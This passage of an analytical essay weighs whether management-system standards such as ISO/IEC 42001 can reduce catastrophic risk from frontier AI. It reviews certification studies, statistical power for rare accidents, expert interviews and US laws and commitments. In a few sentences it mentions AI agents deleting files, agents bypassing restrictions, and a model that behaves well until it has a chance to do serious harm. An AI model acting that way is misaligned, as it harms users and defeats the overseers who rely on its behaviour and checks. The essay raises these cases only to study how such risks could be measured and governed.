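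Lo and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 listed US manufacturers certified to the standard. They found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability were better than otherwise expected. The gains were larger at firms with more complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. That is mildly encouraging for AI, since frontier development is complex and fast. But these manufacturers had established operations and decades of knowledge about how people get hurt in factories.

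Other results are weaker. A study of 5,147 Spanish firms found only a loose link between certification and accidents, and a small study in Iran found no effect on injuries. The Iranian result may be inconclusive, because a study of a few companies can easily miss a 20% improvement. The Spanish result is harder to explain this way because the sample was much larger.

Several things could explain the disagreement. Firms may certify because a customer demands it, then keep the paperwork separate from the work on the shop floor. Auditors may be stricter in some places than in others. The studies also used different outcomes and comparison groups, and an improvement at one site may not show up in a firm-wide figure. Recorded injuries may also rise while actual injuries fall, if certification gets workers to report injuries they used to ignore.

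The US study deserves the most weight because it used detailed injury data and directly addressed selection bias. Its findings make it reasonable to believe that a management-system standard can prevent some harm even if it sets no performance limits. The Spanish study is a good reason not to expect the same benefit everywhere.

### How far this carries over to frontier AI

Factories have accidents often enough to learn from them. If a worker cuts a hand because a machine had no guard, the company can add one and see within months whether it helped. AI developers have many similar problems, such as leaked customer data, agents that delete files and filters that let through obvious requests for malware. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly reduce these, as OHSAS 18001 seems to have reduced injuries. Developers can't learn to prevent a biological weapons catastrophe in this way, because they can't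 wait for several to happen before correcting the cause.

Rare accidents are also very hard to study. As an illustration, suppose a researcher compares certified and uncertified organisations, and accidents in each group follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that happen at a steady average rate. Let *a* be the yearly rate without certification and *b* the rate with it. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

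$$n = \frac{7.84\,(a+b)}{(a-b)^2}$$

organisation-years of data, where one organisation observed for one year counts as one. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which comes from the significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The top of the fraction grows with the random variation in the counts, and the bottom with the square of the difference the researcher is trying to see.

If certification cuts injuries by 20%, from 5 to 4 a year per organisation, a study needs about 71 organisation-years of data from each group, certified and uncertified, to detect the difference. Seventy-one factories in each group could provide that in one year. If certification also cuts serious AI accidents by 20%, but from 0.01 to 0.008 a year per organisation, the study needs about 35,000 organisation-years from each group. With six certified developers and six uncertified ones, that would take nearly 5,900 years.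 Even if certification prevented four out of five accidents, the study would take about 245 years.

These rates are assumptions, because nobody knows the true ones. The formula is only a rough approximation when accidents are few, and it leaves out problems that would make a real study harder. Several leading developers already hold certificates, so there may not be enough similar companies without one to compare them with. Models also change so much from year to year that the accident rate wouldn't stay steady. Even with these limits, the result means that a clean record at certified developers would be almost no evidence about whether certification prevents catastrophes.

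Researchers could learn more by counting more frequent incidents. If each developer had 50 lesser incidents a year, such as an agent bypassing a restriction, and certification cut that to 40, a study would need only about 7 organisation-years of data from each group to detect the difference. Six developers in each group could supply that in about 14 months. The researchers would have to count incidents from the developers' logs themselves, since the companies' own reports might rise after certification because staff had started reporting more. They would also need evidence that fewer small incidents meant a lower risk of a large one. That link is plausible for poor access controls, but much less plausible for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious harm.

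## What researchers and governments conclude

Researchers won't be able to tell from accident figures for a long time whether ISO/IEC 42001 prevents catastrophes, so anyone deciding now has to rely partly on arguments about how standards work. Some of these arguments predate the standard.

### Trust between rival labs

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) made an early and fairly detailed case for optimism about standards. Cihon worried that countries and AI labs would compete so hard that they neglected safety. Labs would trust each other more if they knew how carefully their rivals worked, but complete openness could spread dangerous techniques. A public commitment to a specific standard would reveal something about a lab's practices without revealing its research. Agreement on small matters might then lead to agreement on larger ones, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer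 provided a framework for the Montreal Protocol.

Cihon also expected standards to spread a culture of safety, because staff would regularly follow the same procedures and someone would enforce them. International bodies could spread this culture widely, as they had already spread cybersecurity practices to nearly 160 countries. Governments could add pressure through procurement rules and trade treaties.

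Cihon acknowledged in the report that ISO's work on AI was mainly about market efficiency and that the leading labs that shared these safety concerns were "conspicuously absent" from the committees. The report also acknowledged that the market would not reward standards for basic research. A bank buying a chatbot can ask for a certificate before it signs the contract, but a training experiment has no customer to ask how the lab ran it. Cihon concluded that the AI community and outsiders would have to push for such standards.

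That limitation still applies, since the scopes that certified developers publish mostly describe products. The argument about trust looks weaker. Birch would learn from a certificate that Alder has a limit, but not whether it is 50 or 70, so Birch would have little reason to slow down. Shared limits or published test results would build much more trust.

More recently, Mueller (2026) called consensus standards the most promising "second-best" option when ideal governance is out of reach. Mueller cites the success of standards for earlier digital technologies and argues that standards are better than traditional regulation in several respects, including technical expertise. But AI safety standards lack an advantage that many of those earlier standards had, because an AI model can work without following them, while a phone has to follow the Wi-Fi standard to connect to the network.

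### What fifty standards experts said

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, choosing people who differed as much as possible. Some wrote standards at the traditional bodies, some worked for competing organisations, and others used standards in government or business. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this variety partly because people who write standards have an interest in writing more of them. One interviewee said that to some of these people "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

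Interviews were a sensible method, since there are no public datasets on who adopts which standard and very little information on who drafts them. The results are still informed opinions, and because the sample was chosen for variety, it can't show how common each opinion is.

The experts generally thought that ISO and IEC had strong reputations and sound procedures and that their standards could play some role, but they were much less confident that companies would adopt the standards. A railway will follow a gauge standard without much encouragement because it needs to use the same gauge as its neighbours. A safety standard mainly protects other people, so companies usually need a law, a demanding customer or a threat to their reputation before they adopt one. In some industries a few big buyers can make their suppliers certify, but buyers of general-purpose AI are spread across many sectors.

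Interviewees saw ISO/IEC 42001 as an exception to the low adoption of AI standards. They also suggested that it may make more sense to certify an organisation than a language model, which could change soon after certification. Many felt overwhelmed by the choice of documents, because industry groups and government institutes were also publishing guidance and benchmarks that served much the same purpose as formal standards.

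Committees also had trouble with questions of value. They are good at deciding how to measure something, but fairness depends on circumstances and on the law. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, a selection process may be discriminatory if it picks people from a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most favoured group. One participant said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Committees tend to avoid such disagreements by agreeing on a procedure. This may help explain why ISO/IEC 42001 leaves risk criteria to the company, though Roberts and Ziosi don't draw that conclusion.

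SC 42 has members from all over the world, but participation was unequal. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries often lacked the time and money to take part properly, and one interviewee thought a newcomer needed more than 18 months to get comfortable with the process. Another said that well-paid industry representatives spent 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggled to find five. Some large technology companies also placed experts on several national committees, which gave them influence over more than one vote.

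OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI, however, were largely absent from SC 42's work, much as Cihon had found six years earlier. Interviewees said these companies lacked a tradition of taking part and an incentive to do so. OpenAI has since been certified against a standard that it apparently did little to write. Its absence may have deprived SC 42 of some expertise on frontier models, but more involvement would have given the company more say over the rules for its own audit.

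The last complaint was that ISO's project tracks of up to three years were too slow for many problems with language models. Its faster procedures allowed less scrutiny, which made it easier for companies to get their way. Wider participation could slow the work further, because new arrivals reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Roberts and Ziosi don't claim to have resolved this trade-off.

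They considered letting newer organisations replace the traditional bodies, as happened with internet standards, which ISO tried and largely failed to set. They rejected this because companies have much less incentive to agree on safety rules than on how to connect computers, and the older bodies already have certification schemes and links to governments. They also didn't favour speeding up ISO's procedures, since this could weaken the consensus that gives ISO standards their authority and would still be slower than the alternatives.

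They would prefer formal standards bodies to write down settled, higher-level practice ("trailing-edge" work), and safety institutes and industry groups to write detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" problems. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate a model before release, and a newer organisation would maintain the tests. Shipping containers don't need a separate technical specification, because one standard can state their dimensions and strength, and manufacturers can use it for years.

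Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in language models and say they didn't design the case to represent other areas, so applying their conclusions to catastrophic risk is an inference, and some conclusions transfer better than others. Their points about speed and incentives probably apply even more strongly to frontier AI. Disagreement over values may be smaller, since hardly anyone wants amateurs to be able to make biological weapons, although people still disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Secrecy is a bigger problem here than for bias, because a detailed public test for biological weapons skills could help an attacker.

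### The dispute among safety researchers

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors argued in 2022 that people working on AI safety should put more effort into technical standards, because standards spread good practices and often become the basis for regulation. Governments and courts will probably use whatever standards exist, so safety researchers would do well to help write them.

One objection was that standards slow down only careful developers. On this view, a developer that wants to be safe must go well beyond any standard, so the paperwork distracts it, while a reckless competitor ignores the standard and gets ahead. Defenders replied that the leading developers have plenty of resources and face public scrutiny, which gives them reasons to take part.

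The objection is strongest against a voluntary standard that is burdensome to follow. It is weak against ISO/IEC 42001, because a large company can get certified without much delay, as IBM did. But a standard that barely slows companies down is also unlikely to stop a dangerous release. A demanding standard would be more useful, but it would put careful developers at a greater disadvantage unless the law required their competitors to follow it too.

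A member of the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act answered another objection, that a committee has nothing to write down because nobody knows how to verify that a very powerful AI system is safe. If experts can't agree on any evidence that would show a type of system to be safe enough, the standard offers that system no way to comply, and the developer can't sell it where the law requires compliance. On this view, wildly unpredictable systems are the easiest to deal with, because experts quickly agree that no test would make them acceptable.

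This could work for a standard that sets a required level of safety and is backed by law, though even then the AI Act gives companies other ways to show that they comply. Committees can also respond to disagreement by letting each company choose its own limit, as SC 42 did in ISO/IEC 42001. Committees that include industry experts seem more likely to compromise on a process than to leave a whole class of products with no way to reach the market.

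A simpler limit is that standards usually spread practices that the leading developers have already worked out. This raises the minimum, which is worthwhile when there are many developers, but it gives the leaders no guidance on handling a danger they are the first to meet.

Government AI safety institutes might be able to help, since they test frontier models and don't sell them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes that they bring their technical expertise and ability to convene people into international standard-setting, and sets out three models for cooperation between countries. The institutes seem well suited to this, but their links with the formal standards bodies appeared weak when Roberts and Ziosi examined them. Two industry groups, MLCommons and the Partnership on AI, already had formal liaisons with the ISO/IEC committees.

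### New standards for frontier AI

The United States now has a standards project specifically for the most capable AI models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to join INCITS 594202x, a planned framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. INCITS is an ANSI-accredited American committee for information technology standards. The project covers the whole risk management process and, unlike ISO/IEC 42001, names advanced cyber and biological threats as examples.

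The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supports the project. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would ensure that risk management "keeps pace with the technology itself". Meserole was due to chair a session on the subject at ANSI's conference in July, with speakers from Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. The call for participants is the project's latest public stage, and no draft seems to have followed.

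The Forum's support makes frontier developers more likely to take part, which would address the absence described by Cihon and by Roberts and Ziosi. It will also give the companies with the most to lose from strict limits a lot of influence over the text. The open call for participants reduces this risk only if people from outside the industry have the time to attend.

Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, would meet a different need, for test results that can be compared. Suppose Alder and Birch had tested their models with different questions, graders and amounts of help for the participants. Their scores of 32 would then mean different things. A common method could fix much of this, but it would need regular updates, since the answers to an old benchmark may be in a model's training data and raise its score.

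A standards body could also agree on a list of early warning signs for each dangerous capability, and developers could cite that list in their own frameworks. Outsiders could then at least see when two companies were looking for different signs.

### How much weight the law gives to standards

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier safety framework that describes how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 or require a certificate. But a developer that committed to the standard in its framework would be legally bound to follow it, because a developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework. A finished INCITS standard would fit the same provision and would probably be more relevant to the catastrophic risks that the law covers.

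Like SB 53, new legislation increasingly relies on companies' frameworks to hold them accountable, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The study assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. This is a good use of settled practice because it let the researchers judge a new kind of document, even though none of the older industries had a ready-made limit for AI.

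Colorado's 2024 AI law gave ISO/IEC 42001 a more explicit role. It named the standard, along with NIST's risk management framework, as a reference for judging whether a company's risk programme was reasonable. Following a recognised framework could also help a company defend itself if it found and corrected a violation. But the law covered discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it did not use the standard to address catastrophic risk. Legislators reopened the law in 2025 to delay its start, and the 2024 wording shows how a state can use the standard but may not reflect what Colorado requires now.

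The federal government has taken a different approach to frontier models under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Under the order, national security agencies build classified tests of a model's cyber capabilities. If a model crosses a secret threshold, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer first releases it to "trusted partners", selected organisations that get the model early.

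The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

None of this seems to give much weight to ISO/IEC 42001. The government's decision depends on what a model can do, which a certificate doesn't show. A certificate might still affect which partners the government trusts or how far it relies on a developer's own tests. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), had not published it by September, so this is hard to rule out.

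Certification may matter more to a separate agreement. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and "robust internal controls", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the White House expects the companies to set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an external auditor to verify the safety of their models.

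An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could cover part of the commitment on internal controls, and some companies have already had one. It would not verify that a model is safe. If the final terms are vague, a company could be tempted to present its existing certificate as the independent audit, so what the auditor has to examine matters a great deal.

### A gap or a first layer

The new projects may mean that ISO/IEC 42001 left out something essential, or that it was meant only as a first layer. The second reading fits how management-system standards usually work, with general requirements first and more specialised documents later. It also fits the division of labour that Roberts and Ziosi recommend. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes frontier safety frameworks as a layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, added to a company's broader policies.

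But the Forum also justifies the extra layer by saying that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some of these risks. ANSI says the new framework will be "fit-for-purpose" and will cover the full risk management lifecycle. If the existing standards already handled the basic process well for frontier AI, a shorter document with tests and limits might have been enough. This suggests a gap in those standards, but the evidence is weak because standards bodies often write overlapping documents.

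It helps to compare who sets the limit on risk under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42119-8 (proposed) | How to benchmark and red-team generative AI | Nobody, if it only standardises the method |
| INCITS 594202x (in development) | How to manage risks unique to frontier AI | Not yet public |
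| California's SB 53 | Publishing and following a frontier safety framework | The company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | The NSA director, for government access only |

The first-layer reading is reasonable for methods and procedures. A developer could add the INCITS framework to its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, run its tests by the method in ISO/IEC 42119-8 and have one auditor check both. The gap reading is more convincing on limits, because no public document in the table defines when a model is too dangerous to release. The INCITS project could change that if its members agree on a threshold that a developer can fail. If they let each developer choose its own threshold, Alder and Birch could both comply with the new standard as easily as with ISO/IEC 42001.
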